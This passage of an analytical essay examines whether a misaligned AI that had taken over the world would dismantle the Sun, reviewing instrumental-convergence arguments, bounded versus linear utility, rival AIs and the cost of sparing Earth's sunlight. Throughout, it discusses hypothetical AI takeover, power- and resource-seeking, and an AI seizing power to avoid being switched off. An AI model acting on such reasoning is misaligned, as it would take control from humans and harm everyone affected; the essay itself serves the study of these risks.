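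The theorems are also hard to apply to the Sun. In the asteroid example, the AI loses options by doing nothing, but an AI that leaves the Sun alone this century can still dismantle it in the next, having lost only a little hydrogen and some time. Once it has dismantled the Sun, it can't easily put it back. Taylor's answer was that the AI could later convert the machines into something else. That would keep most uses of the matter available, but it wouldn't restore the solar system as it is now. So an AI that only wanted to keep its options open, and hadn't decided how to use the Sun, would have a reason to wait. The reason to act becomes stronger only over very long periods, as the hydrogen burns and distant galaxies pass out of reach.

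### From possible goals to likely ones

Counting possible goals predicts behaviour only if each goal is about equally likely, and training doesn't pick goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements of the rewards may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good goal.

Thorstad uses his own values to illustrate the problem. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He could also blackmail or murder her, so most ways of reassigning his values among these acts would make him a criminal. But the number of terrible things a person could want has little to do with how they came to want what they do, so it doesn't follow that Thorstad was lucky to turn out law-abiding.

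He also objects to counting states, using a thought experiment called Dreamland. Suppose an AI could permanently enter a huge network of harmless states where it would do nothing but count sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that entering is best for most goals. If real AI systems would enter, teaching them about Dreamland would be an easy way to make them safe. If they wouldn't, because a sensible agent sees that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour.

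The Dreamland objection applies fully to the Sun. Taking the Sun apart would let an AI arrange the Sun's atoms in vastly more ways, but an AI that wanted to keep one island tidy would be indifferent between nearly all of those arrangements. Having more of them would give it no reason to take the Sun apart. It would have a reason only if it could do something with the matter that was useful for that goal.

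The example of the old lady is less convincing for a misaligned AI. Thorstad's upbringing presumably aimed at decent values and succeeded, while a misaligned AI's training has, by definition, produced goals that its makers didn't intend. Thorstad replies to this kind of worry with a test of a language model. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. When he suggested infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons. The model evidently understood that its makers wouldn't want the goal pursued by any means necessary. But a model's answers in conversation are weak evidence of what it would do with power, and an AI that had taken over the world would already have ignored such reasons or judged them outweighed.

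When training fails to produce the intended goal, it seems more likely to produce a similar goal than a random one. An AI trained to be helpful might end up wanting approval, solved problems, or high scores. Whether such a goal calls for a star's worth of resources depends on its details, and judging that requires evidence about training that the theorems don't provide.

### Random desires and near-absolute power

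Gallow instead assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AI's desires are random. He calls the AI Sia and supposes that knowing how much she likes one possible world gives no evidence about how much she likes another. In a single choice between two acts, she is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one brings more resources.

Gallow does find three biases when the choices are more complicated. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that keep her desires as they are, and acts that lead to more choices later. To explain the third bias, he imagines a game that offers one prize a day and ends as soon as Sia takes one. She will take the first prize only if she prefers it to everything that might come later. With ten prizes, the chance of that is one in ten, for the same reason that most goals favoured capturing the asteroid.

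But Gallow denies that a bias towards further choices is a bias towards resources, or even towards staying alive. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which gives her the same choice again if she survives. Other things being equal, if she forms a plan and sticks to it, she is much more likely to play. He adds that one choice can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but few will say either.

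Gallow's mathematics holds for random desires, which are very strange. If Sia's opinion of one world is no guide to her opinion of another, we can't infer from her liking a million paperclips whether she would like a million and one. Almost any goal a designer or a training process might produce has more of a pattern than that. The pattern matters because an agent that wants more of some product can usually use more energy and material to make it. Random desires could also require a lot of resources. If Sia has a separate opinion of every possible arrangement of the solar system, she will have a favourite, and she will probably need control of the Sun to bring it about.

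Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends part of what Gallow doubts. Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or make them more or less probable. An agent with a random goal is more likely than not to take a move that preserves all its existing options and adds others. Any agent that isn't indifferent to everything will take a move that expands its options in every direction, and will accept at least a small risk to do so. Money, energy and computing power might expand options in this way, since they help with whatever an agent tries to do, though Tarsney admits that this "involves quite a bit of idealization".

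Most real choices give up some options to gain others, and then it may be impossible to say which choice gives more power. Tarsney proves this with an example, shown here with ten possible outcomes. An agent can either rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely, or make one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that likes every outcome except one should rule that one out, because it is then certain of a good result instead of having an 11 in 12 chance. An agent that likes only one outcome should make that one more likely, which gives it a 1 in 4 chance instead of 1 in 9. So neither option gives more power in a sense that would predict what both agents do.

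This difficulty shrinks for an agent that has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power helps with nearly every goal, so Tarsney expects most agents to find it tempting unless they would have to give up a lot to get it or already expect to do very well without it. He thinks his results support much weaker conclusions about agents in a world with many rivals, where even the strongest can't hope for near-absolute power.

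A takeover therefore looks like the strongest case for Tarsney's version of convergence, but the AI would use the Sun only after taking over. By then, its control of the Earth might already let it achieve nearly every outcome it cares about. If its goals concern the Earth, adding the Sun barely increases its power. The Sun adds a great deal only if the AI cares about something that one planet can't supply.

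### What a narrower claim can support

Carlsmith limits his argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* to agents that are intelligent and strategic enough and that plan in the right way. He argues that, by default, these agents would have reasons to gain and keep power because it would help them pursue their objectives. In Thorstad's version of the argument, Carlsmith claims only that some misaligned systems would seek power over humans on a large scale.

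Restricting the argument to strategic planners barely weakens it here, since an AI would probably need to plan well to take over the world unless people had already handed it most of the control. The claim about "some" systems is a good reply to people who doubt that AI is dangerous. As Tarsney remarks, a 50% chance that the first superintelligent AI would seek power is more than enough to worry about. The claim is less useful for predicting what happens to the Sun, because the prediction has to be true of the particular AI that takes over. That AI is likely to be more ambitious than average, since an AI that only wants to deliver milk would seldom need to take over the world. But an AI with very limited aims might still seize power to avoid being switched off.

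There is also a dispute about what it means for resources to "promote" a goal. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of this, and that existing accounts, including those based on probability, don't support dangerous kinds of convergence. The dispute has practical consequences for the Sun. Suppose an AI has a 99.9999% chance of achieving its goal with the Earth's resources, so that using the Sun could raise that chance by at most one in a million. If any increase counts as promoting a goal, the Sun is useful to the AI, but perhaps not useful enough to justify the effort.

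Convergence is also supposed to keep the AI's goals stable, which matters for a project that might take thousands of years. Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. But *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and others, argues that an agent can be fully rational about means and ends without preserving its goals. If so, an AI could stop dismantling the Sun halfway through without making a mistake. It might keep the goal anyway, for instance because its designers or the AI itself had built it into every machine.

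### Why the result would be computers

In most of these arguments, computing power is one resource among several. They don't show why an AI would turn most of the Sun's matter into computers instead of storing the hydrogen or building something else.

Taylor's explanation, that more computing helps technology improve, holds only while there are important discoveries left to make. The Sun weighs as much as 333,000 Earths. If one Earth's worth of computers could work out how to dismantle the Sun, as she expects, an AI would need a different reason to turn the rest of it into computers. Competition with other AIs might be one. Otherwise, the AI would have to want something close to computing for its own sake.

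For some goals, more resources always help. An AI whose goal is to write out the digits of π needs about 3.3 bits of memory for each digit, so it can always use more memory. An AI whose goal is to create as many minds as possible, whether copies of itself or others, would probably run them on computers, and more matter would let it run more of them. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a system that turned the planet, and everyone on it, into computing resources to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. But a proof is finite, so the system could stop once it had found and checked one, unless it was never satisfied that the proof was correct.

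A goal that needs physical objects can give an AI reason to take the Sun apart without turning most of it into computers. For example, an AI that wants as many steel paperclips as possible has an excellent reason to take the Sun apart, and a reason to collect its light first. Elements heavier than helium make up only about 1.4% of the Sun, so the AI would have to make most of the iron by fusion, as very large stars do. It would need computers to run all this. But suppose, for illustration, that computers weighing as much as the Earth were enough to turn 99% of the remaining matter into paperclips. More computers might raise that figure towards 100% but never beyond it, so the AI would turn nearly all of the Sun into paperclips, because giving much more than 1% of the Sun's mass to computing would leave it with fewer paperclips.

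Goals about particular places or people usually need far fewer resources. An AI that wanted to keep one island exactly as it is would need energy to protect it, and either sunlight or an artificial replacement. Over billions of years it might remove some of the Sun's gas, since Harry's simulation suggests that this would keep the Earth habitable for much longer, but it could just store the gas. A goal about one person could need more computing if the AI wanted to predict everything that might harm that person, but it is hard to see how this would use up a star.

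Of these goals, only those about digits and minds require a solar mass of computers. Nobody knows how common each kind of goal would be among AIs able to take over. Companies train language models mostly on text, code and problems with checkable answers, which might make goals that need thought more likely than goals about objects. The same training could just as well produce an AI that cares about particular tasks and the people who set them, and that might be content with a few data centres.

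## Whether an AI's wants would have a limit

An AI that was content with a few data centres would have no use for a Dyson swarm, even if it could easily build one. A preference is satiable if some finite amount of resources fully meets it, and insatiable if more resources always help. Much of the dispute over whether an AI would turn the Sun into computers is about which kind of preference it would have. But an AI with an insatiable preference can still want more only weakly, so it also matters how much it would risk to get more.

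### Linear and bounded utility

Utility is a number that represents how good an agent thinks an outcome is. An agent with linear utility gains as much from its thousandth star as from its first. An agent with bounded utility has a maximum utility, so extra resources add less and less as it approaches that maximum.

Bostrom uses a bet to distinguish a linear agent from one whose wants have a limit. Suppose an agent can keep what it has or toss a coin for double or nothing. A linear agent is indifferent, because an even chance of twice as much is worth the same to it as what it has now. An agent that already has all it wants refuses, because it could lose everything and would gain nothing by winning.

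An agent can have both insatiable preferences and bounded utility if every extra star makes things slightly better for it, but its utility could never pass a certain limit even with all the stars in the universe. An agent with no such limit can also refuse Bostrom's bet. If each doubling of its resources is equally good for it, then having nothing is infinitely bad, so it would never toss the coin. It would still want the Sun a great deal, because going from the sunlight that reaches Earth to the Sun's whole output takes 31 doublings, nearly four more than going from the output of one large power station to the sunlight that reaches Earth.

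Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) is a proposal to train AI systems towards bounded utility, so that takeover tempts them less. The main example is an AI whose utility from *w* dollars is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

which can never exceed 1. Suppose this AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and gets nothing if it fails. Humans offer to pay it for cooperating, and it thinks there is a 51% chance that they will keep their word. About $394 is enough to make it cooperate, because $394 already takes it 98% of the way to its ceiling. A linear AI with the same chance of success would hold out for more than half the universe. (*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* is a related proposal for AIs that want something cheap, such as a high score.)

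Forethought acknowledges that an AI almost certain of success would take over anyway, since accepting the payment would then be riskier. A takeover therefore wouldn't prove that the AI's utility was linear, but it would be some evidence, because AIs with linear utility would attempt takeover at much worse odds, and some of those attempts might succeed.

### One insatiable want

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that anything would satisfy a superintelligence. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare its wants to a person's. A diver whose equipment fails will fight for air, but hardly anyone hoards oxygen at home. If the diver also wants to improve the world, though, more resources would always help with that, so the diver's preferences as a whole are insatiable. Similarly, an AI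 might be able to satisfy nearly all its wants with one nuclear power station, but a single insatiable want would still give it a use for the rest of the universe.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that the messier an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one of them is hard to satisfy. For example, if an AI had 100 unrelated wants, each with a 3% chance of being insatiable, the chance that at least one was insatiable would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%.

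One insatiable want does make the whole mixture insatiable, but the mixture may be insatiable only in a very weak sense. Suppose the value of the insatiable want grows linearly with the energy the AI has, and that with Earth's sunlight it counts for a millionth as much as everything else put together. The Sun's output is about 2.2 billion times as large, so with the whole Sun this want would count for about 2,200 times as much as everything else could, and it would determine what the AI did. But if the want's value is bounded and can never be more than a millionth of the total, the AI will pursue it only when doing so puts almost nothing else at risk.

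A messy set of goals is also more likely to include some that count against expansion. For example, training might leave an AI with a dislike of making irreversible changes or copying itself. If such a dislike were strong enough, the AI could prefer to leave the Sun alone even if it had a use for it.

### A power station and a star

Suppose an AI's utility is

U = R/(R + k),

where *R* is the power it controls and *k* is the power at which it is half satisfied. Let *k* be 10⁹ watts, the output of one large power station. *U* always rises with *R*, so the preference is insatiable, but it can't exceed 1. With all the sunlight that reaches Earth, about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, *U* is already 0.999999994. Going from there to the whole Sun adds about six billionths of full satisfaction.

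This AI would expand if doing so had no downside, but it would stay where it is if expansion carried more than about a 1 in 170 million chance of losing everything it already has and brought no other benefit. An AI with larger wants would accept a much greater risk. The table gives the largest chance of losing everything that an AI would accept to go from using the sunlight that reaches Earth to using the Sun's whole output.

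| Power at which the AI is half satisfied | Satisfaction with Earth's sunlight | Largest acceptable chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|
| One power station (10⁹ watts) | 99.9999994% | 6 in a billion |
| Humanity's present use (2 × 10¹³ watts) | 99.99% | 1 in 8,500 |
| Earth's sunlight (1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts) | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| The Sun's output (3.8 × 10²⁶ watts) | 0.00000004% | All but about 1 in a billion |

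The AI in the last row has bounded utility, but it would gamble for the Sun almost as recklessly as an AI with linear utility. So we need to know roughly how much it takes to bring an AI's utility near its ceiling, not just that a ceiling exists. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly note that an AI satisfied by one galaxy would still take the galaxy.

The shape of the curve matters too. The AI's utility might instead be 1 − e^(−R/k), the same form as Forethought's example. If *k* were the output of one power station and *R* were all the sunlight reaching Earth, the most utility the AI could still gain would be a decimal with about 74 million zeros after the point, and almost any risk would outweigh that gain.

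Expansion is very unlikely to be free in the sense the AI in the first row needs. That AI would have to release self-copying machines, let them multiply for decades, and be confident that the chance of disaster was below six in a billion. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* that people who say they have no vast ambitions would still ask a friendly genie to wipe out malaria. They probably would, but this genie reliably gives people what they actually want and warns them of side effects, so the example shows only what people would do when a large change is nearly free.

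Staying on Earth is also risky, because an AI there could lose everything to an asteroid or a human revolt. Six billionths is so small that risks like these would usually determine whether the AI expanded. An AI with modest wants would therefore expand as far as doing so made what it already had safer. Backups on a few moons and a system for deflecting asteroids might remove most of the danger, and would use a tiny share of the Sun's light.

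### Certainty and defence

An AI could also keep expanding because it was never completely sure that it had succeeded. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, gives the example of an agent that wants only to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it always does better by checking again than by stopping. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, describes Bostrom's version with exactly a million paperclips, in which the AI builds computronium to keep getting better at judging whether it has met its goal. This version leads directly to the strongest prediction about the Sun, because the AI wants the matter for computers.

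Checking has steeply diminishing returns, though. If each independent check catches nine mistakes out of ten, only one mistake in 10²⁰ gets through 20 checks, and an AI wouldn't need to turn a star into a computer to count ten paperclips 20 times. The remaining doubt would be about errors that all the checks share, such as a faulty idea of what a paperclip is. A very large computer might help a little with those, so an AI with nothing better to do might build one, but only if building it took almost no effort or resources.

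An AI that cares about the paperclips themselves also benefits from checking them only while it can still correct a mistake. An AI that wants to feel certain might be harder to satisfy, or much easier if it can raise its own confidence directly.

Defence is a better reason for open-ended expansion. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI whose only aim is to paint a particular car red. It could then build defences so that nobody ever painted the car blue. If it wanted to protect the car until the end of time, it might gather matter from across the universe in case aliens arrived millions of years later. No amount of defence would obviously be enough, because an intelligent opponent may have a galaxy's resources and, unlike an asteroid, could become more dangerous in response to the AI's preparations.

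Even a small risk of this kind could matter more than any direct use of the Sun. Suppose the AI that is half satisfied by a power station thinks there is one chance in a million that outsiders will someday take everything from it, and that the Sun's resources would cut this risk by a tenth. The extra safety would be worth a ten-millionth of full satisfaction, about 17 times the gain from using the energy directly. The AI would have to weigh this benefit against the dangers of expanding, which could easily be larger.

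Forethought considers a related worry about AIs with bounded utility. An AI that cares about the number of paperclips in the world might seize control because unpredictable events would otherwise make that number very uncertain. Forethought concludes that this reason for seizing control is extremely weak and that humans could outweigh it by paying the AI slightly more. That reply works only before a takeover, because humans would have much less to offer afterwards.

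### Distant years, particular places and rules

Besides a low ceiling, several features of an AI's goals could limit what it took. It might value later outcomes less than earlier ones, which economists call discounting. If an outcome loses 1% of its value for each year of delay, it keeps only about 0.004% of its value after a delay of 1,000 years.

Discounting at that rate would barely limit a linear AI, because the Sun's output is so large. The AI would value a year of the Sun's full output 1,000 years from now at nearly 100,000 times a year of Earth's sunlight today. The delay would have to exceed 2,100 years before the two were equal. Even at a discount rate of 10% a year, the output of a swarm that took 50 years to finish would be worth about 11 million times as much as Earth's sunlight.

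Discounting has more effect on very long projects. An AI that discounts at 1% a year would now give almost no weight to finishing Taylor's 10,000-year dismantling of the Sun. But it could decide one step at a time. It would take the next step whenever the benefits would come soon enough to justify the effort, and a century later it would make the same calculation again. Its machines could therefore reach stars that the AI didn't care about when it started.

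An AI that discounted the future at 1% a year would have little reason to save the Sun's hydrogen, because energy billions of years away would be worth practically nothing to it. It might just collect the light. The argument that discounting weakens most is SC2_Alexandros's, which was that an AI planning billions of years ahead would dim the Sun to make its fuel last. An AI that discounted the future could still take the Sun apart for building material if the material was useful soon enough.

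A goal about a particular place or period may need far fewer resources. Limiting the goal to one place isn't always enough, since the AI might want to defend that place forever. A deadline is more effective. An AI that wants a car to stay red until the end of this century has no reason to prepare for aliens who might come in a million years, because it can't do anything more for the goal after the century ends. But a deadline wouldn't stop an AI that wanted to make as many paperclips as possible by 2200 from building a swarm, and the AI would have a strong reason to build it quickly.

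A strict rule about how an AI may pursue its goals removes an option however much the AI would gain by it, so even an AI with linear utility might leave the Sun alone. For example, an AI that refused to build self-copying machines couldn't follow Armstrong and Sandberg's plan. Forethought loosely describes what AI companies now aim for as constrained instruction-following, so training already includes some rules. An AI that seized power has presumably broken, or never properly learned, the most important of them, but it might still follow others. However, rules have gaps, and an AI that mustn't build self-copying machines might still design another AI that could.

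### Helpers that want more

In *Can we just make it lazy?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they think "satisficing", or accepting any outcome that is good enough, isn't stable in an AI. A satisficing AI would have no objection to building an AI that never stopped, or to changing itself into one. They compare it to a very lazy person, who seems safe to be around but might well create a hard-working servant if there were an easy way to do it.

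*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* describes the argument about adding wants together as a simplification of a deeper reason. According to the paper, a mind that pushes towards its goals has a simpler and more stable structure than one that pushes a little, avoids pushing too much, and also avoids building anything that pushes harder. The paper predicts that training an AI to be lazy would produce a superficial change that wouldn't last as the AI grew more capable. This prediction is based on what it describes as a recurring lesson of past research, and nobody can yet test it on a superintelligence.

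Forethought argues that bounded utility of the kind in its example would be stable. An AI with that utility satisfies the standard axioms of rational choice, so nobody could exploit it with a series of trades that each looked good to the AI but together left it worse off. If it dislikes each of a set of independent bets, it also dislikes the whole set, so being offered a bet many times gives it no reason to take more risks.

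These positions conflict less than they seem to. A satisficer doesn't care what its helper does once things are good enough, but an AI with bounded utility does, because a helper that wants more could take what the AI already has, and the AI has very little to gain from extra resources. Forethought's argument shows that an AI with such preferences would have no reason to change them, but not that training would produce them. Forethought also says that its methods might not carry over from small bets to a real chance of takeover.

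Gans, an economist, built a formal model of the danger from helpers. In it, an agent with more power can take everything from any agent with less. A paperclip-making AI starts with no power. Gans assumes that it can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in doing so.

Gans says a control problem exists when the new AI has different interests from its creator, wants more resources than its creator and all weaker agents hold, and is stronger than its creator. An AI that specialises in gaining power meets all three conditions. Once switched on, it would take the paperclip AI's resources to gain more power and leave nothing for paperclips. The paperclip AI foresees this, so it never switches on the power-seeking AI. It does use AIs that specialise in research, because they can't take its resources. Those research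 AIs won't build a power-seeking AI either, because they foresee that it would take their resources too.

Gans discusses two ways his conclusion could fail. First, the AI might give its helper the goal of handing over whatever it took. He doubts this would work, because the helper could never be sure it wouldn't need more power later. Second, the AI might become more powerful without creating a separate agent, and he leaves open whether it could do this and keep its original goal. Another economist, Thompson (2025), assumes in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* that the AI is strong enough to control any helper it makes, which he calls the harder case.

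Taken literally, Gans's model would stop an AI from taking other agents' resources but not from building a Dyson swarm. Power in the model means the ability to take resources from other agents, and nobody owns the Sun. Learning to use resources that nobody holds is research, which Gans's AI is willing to delegate. An AI that has taken over the world has also presumably solved Gans's problem already, or never faced it.

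The machines running a swarm around the Sun would control far more energy than an AI on Earth, so they might overpower it. The AI could at least watch them closely, since a signal from Earth reaches Mercury in minutes. Getting an answer from Proxima Centauri would take eight and a half years, and a copy of the AI whose goals had changed could build a lot in that time. An AI that didn't fully trust its copies might therefore collect the Sun's light and leave the nearby stars alone.

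### When there are rivals

If several AIs shared control of the solar system after a takeover, even those with modest wants might take the Sun to protect themselves, as in Taylor's scenario of competing agents.

Suppose two AIs each have as much power as Earth's sunlight provides, and each would be half satisfied by one power station. If each is sure that the other is modest, neither has much to gain by expanding. But suppose one thinks there is a 1% chance that the other is ambitious, and that an ambitious rival would outgrow it and take everything. Expanding could then raise its chance of keeping what it has by up to one percentage point. That is more than a million times the gain from using the Sun's energy, which is six billionths of full satisfaction. When the second AI sees the first one building, it has a similar reason to start. If a swarm can grow 700-fold in five years, as in Armstrong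 and Sandberg's plan, neither can safely wait long to see what the other does.

Over longer periods, competition might also determine which AIs control the most resources. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, argues that selection may eventually determine how settlers behave at the frontier, whatever most of them prefer. Those who send out more probes, or faster ones, reach new territory first, and their successors launch the next wave. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* extends this argument to values. An agent that likes spreading for its own sake will tend to acquire more resources than an agent that objects to causing "space pollution".

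Selection of this kind works against every limit discussed so far. AIs that are easily satisfied, heavily discount the future or refuse to build self-copying machines would lose ground to AIs without these traits. The winners could still care about things other than expansion, because an AI with almost any long-term goal can expand first and pursue the goal later.

Selection also needs differences between competitors, and usually many generations. If an AI copied its goals exactly into every probe, there would be no differences in goals to select between. *Space races*, a paper about how fast civilisations could settle the universe, points out that Hanson's settlers travel short distances, so competition has many generations in which to change them. Long-range settlement needs few generations and limited resources, so selection has less opportunity to act. *Space races* also cautions that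 the long-range model wasn't designed for speed, and that settlers racing one another might behave differently.

The Sun is close enough for rivalry to matter without any of this. Two AIs in the same solar system could start a race in the first generation purely because they didn't trust each other.

Competition can sometimes limit how much the powerful take. In one of Thompson's models, several superintelligent AIs want what people produce, and people can move from one AI's territory to another's. An AI that took too much would drive people away and lose future income, so each AI takes less than it could. This restraint depends on people being able to leave, so it doesn't protect the Sun's hydrogen, which can't move to another AI's territory.

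### When a settlement would remove the pressure

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, identifies three conditions that could in principle stop competitive pressure from leading a civilisation to a future almost nobody would have chosen: a world government, strong coordination between many parties, and a strong advantage for defence over attack. He writes about humanity, but the same conditions would matter to rival AIs. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, similarly thinks the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

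If the AIs merged into one, or set up an authority that none of them could defy, they would have no rivals to fear. Coordination without such an authority would be harder, because each AI would need to detect forbidden construction and respond before the builder became too strong. A large swarm would be easy to spot because it would block sunlight and give off heat. A small self-copying factory inside an asteroid might not be, and with 700-fold growth every five years, finding it five years late could mean facing an opponent 700 times as large.

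Rival AIs would also have to reach an agreement early. An AI can inspect its rivals' mines on Mercury, but once probes have left for other stars, every report about them is years out of date. What happens to the nearby stars might therefore be decided by the time the first probes launch.

If defence were much easier than attack, monitoring would matter less, because an AI with one well-protected power station could ignore a neighbour with a swarm. Nobody knows whether it would be. An AI with most of the Sun's output could direct enormous energy at an opponent, but an AI with hidden backups throughout the outer solar system would be very hard to destroy completely.

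Even a reliable settlement would save the Sun only if all the AIs involved had modest wants. Suppose one AI is half satisfied by the output of a single power station, while another values each extra unit of power as much as the last. They could agree that the modest AI always has as much power as Earth receives in sunlight, with guarantees against attack, and that the ambitious one gets everything else. The modest AI would give up about six billionths of full satisfaction, so it would have little reason to refuse, and the ambitious AI could then start converting the Sun into computers without a fight.

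## What it would cost to leave the Sun alone, and what might make an AI pay

The fourth premise is that nothing the AI values or fears would outweigh what it gains from the Sun. Testing this means comparing the AI's possible motives for restraint with what it would give up, which depends on what it spares. It could let sunlight reach Earth and collect the rest. It could leave the Sun in one piece, with or without collectors around it. Or it could keep people alive somewhere else, under lamps, and do as it liked with both Earth and the Sun. Because of this last option, a motive for sparing people isn't automatically a motive for sparing the Sun.

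### The price of Earth's sunlight

Seen from the Sun, Earth is a small disc of radius *r* at a distance *d*. It covers

πr²/4πd² = (r/2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

of the sky. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky compares this with the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. The same fraction of Arnault's $170 billion is about $77.

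That figure is for a gap no wider than Earth that follows Earth around its orbit. A permanent gap along the whole orbit would form a band around the sky and cover r/d of it, or about 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. This is nearly 100,000 times as much, equivalent to about $7 million of Arnault's money.

Both figures assume that the collectors are close to Earth's orbit. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, the gap has to be much bigger, because the Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth and people need to see all of it to get full daylight. The moving gap then covers about 0.0014% of the swarm and the permanent one about 0.7%. Most of the light that escaped would miss Earth, so an AI could reduce the loss by catching that light with a second set of collectors further out. A permanent gap is also hard to keep clear, because any collector whose orbit is tilted relative to Earth's crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice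 per orbit. It would be easier for each collector to turn edge-on as it passed between Earth and the Sun.

A gap in the swarm wouldn't be enough to keep Earth habitable. The swarm would turn nearly all the energy it caught into heat, which it would have to radiate away. If it radiated evenly in all directions from inside Earth's orbit, Earth would receive about as much power in infrared as it now gets from sunlight, on top of the sunlight coming through the gap. That is more than enough to boil away the oceans eventually. To prevent this, the AI would have to deliberately point its radiators elsewhere or put up a heat shield, though either would take little effort compared with building the swarm.

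Keeping people alive without Earth's sunlight would take far less energy. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output, would be enough for everyone. That figure leaves out the losses in making food, but even if crops grown under lamps stored only 1% of the light as food, the share would be about 2 × 10⁻¹³.

### The price of waiting

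How much an AI gives up by leaving the Sun intact depends on where else it can go. The Sun contains about 99.9% of the solar system's matter, so an AI that will never leave the solar system would give up almost all the matter it could use, but one that will settle other galaxies would give up only one star among a great many. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) counts about 20 billion galaxies within reach, containing at least 10²¹ stars in total.

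Commenters on Taylor's essay, though, argued mainly about delay. Every year cosmic expansion carries some galaxies out of reach. If an AI could launch its probes sooner by dismantling the Sun, it would reach fewer galaxies by leaving the Sun alone.

One participant, Raemon, put the loss from a two-year delay at 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the universe, or 200 galaxies containing 80 trillion stars. These figures came from a quick estimate by an AI model, and they imply a total of 500 billion galaxies, which is 25 times Ord's count of the galaxies we can reach. The estimate may have counted the galaxies we can see instead. Ord says that about 95% of those are already out of reach, which implies that we can see some 400 billion.

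But the fraction is right. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) puts the loss at about one part in five billion each year, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ over two years. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. The reachable region is a sphere with a radius of about 16.5 billion light-years, and its edge moves inwards by one light-year every year. In percentage terms, a sphere's volume shrinks three times as fast as its radius, so the region loses about one part in 5.5 billion each year. If it starts with 20 billion galaxies, a two-year delay loses about eight of them, which contain some 400 billion stars, not 80 trillion.

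Other estimates of the yearly loss agree, though they look different. Freethink's *94% of the universe's galaxies are permanently beyond our reach* puts it at about 160 billion stars, enough for one major galaxy. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) cites Ord for three galaxies. Ord's totals imply an average of about 50 billion stars per galaxy, so 160 billion stars is roughly three average galaxies.

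Aliens could increase the loss from delay by claiming space while the AI waited. This is why Matolcsi's estimate under Taylor's essay, a billionth of the reachable universe per year, was higher than Ord's. Matolcsi had argued in his 2024 post that expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light-years away, since otherwise they would have reached us by now, and that a year's delay would therefore lose at most one part in 100 million. If aliens at that distance surrounded us and expanded as fast as the AI, the loss would be nearer three parts in 100 million, again because volume shrinks faster than radius.

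The table puts these prices side by side, using Arnault's fortune as a common scale.

| What the AI gives up | Share it loses | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Light through a gap that follows Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light | $77 |
| Light through a permanent gap along Earth's orbit | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's light | $7 million |
| A year, with no aliens nearby | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of reachable galaxies | $34 |
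| A year, at Matolcsi's upper limit for aliens | 10⁻⁸ of reachable resources | $1,700 |
| The Sun's matter, if the AI will settle every reachable galaxy | At most 10⁻²¹ of reachable stars | Less than a billionth of a dollar |
| The Sun's matter, if the AI will stay in the solar system | 99.9% of the matter | $169.8 billion |

Later in the discussion, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, pointed out that launching probes takes too little energy to give an AI much reason to dismantle the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan needs six hours of the Sun's full output. Even if that estimate were 100 times too low, a complete swarm would collect enough energy in about a month. Greenblatt expected taking Mercury apart to be the bottleneck. Raemon accepted the point and stopped using lost galaxies as an argument for dismantling the Sun, although they still seemed a possible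 reason to use up other parts of the solar system.

Greenblatt's point holds up well when the assumptions change. A thin swarm that caught only 0.1% of the Sun's light would gather six hours' worth of the Sun's full output in 250 days. With the 500-tonne replicators that Armstrong and Sandberg also considered, the launches would need 11,400 years of sunlight, so an AI in a hurry would want another source of energy. Fusing roughly a six-thousandth of Jupiter's hydrogen would supply enough, if the AI could build reactors that ran on ordinary hydrogen. It would need those reactors anyway to take the Sun apart quickly.

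So an AI that wants to reach distant galaxies sooner has little reason to dismantle the Sun, but much more reason to build a swarm quickly, starting with Earth because it is closest. Matolcsi argued in the same discussion that the concession that would really delay an AI is sparing Earth from being turned into a factory at the start. An AI in a hurry might therefore ruin Earth within a few years and leave the Sun burning.

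An AI that wanted the Sun for itself would be harder to deter. If it valued outcomes 1% less for every year of delay, galaxies millions of years away would be worth almost nothing to it, and the Sun would provide most of the value it could ever get. A patient AI with linear utility would also want the Sun eventually, because it wants every star. But it would lose very little by waiting, and it would leave the Sun alone for good if, for any reason, it valued doing so more than one extra star.

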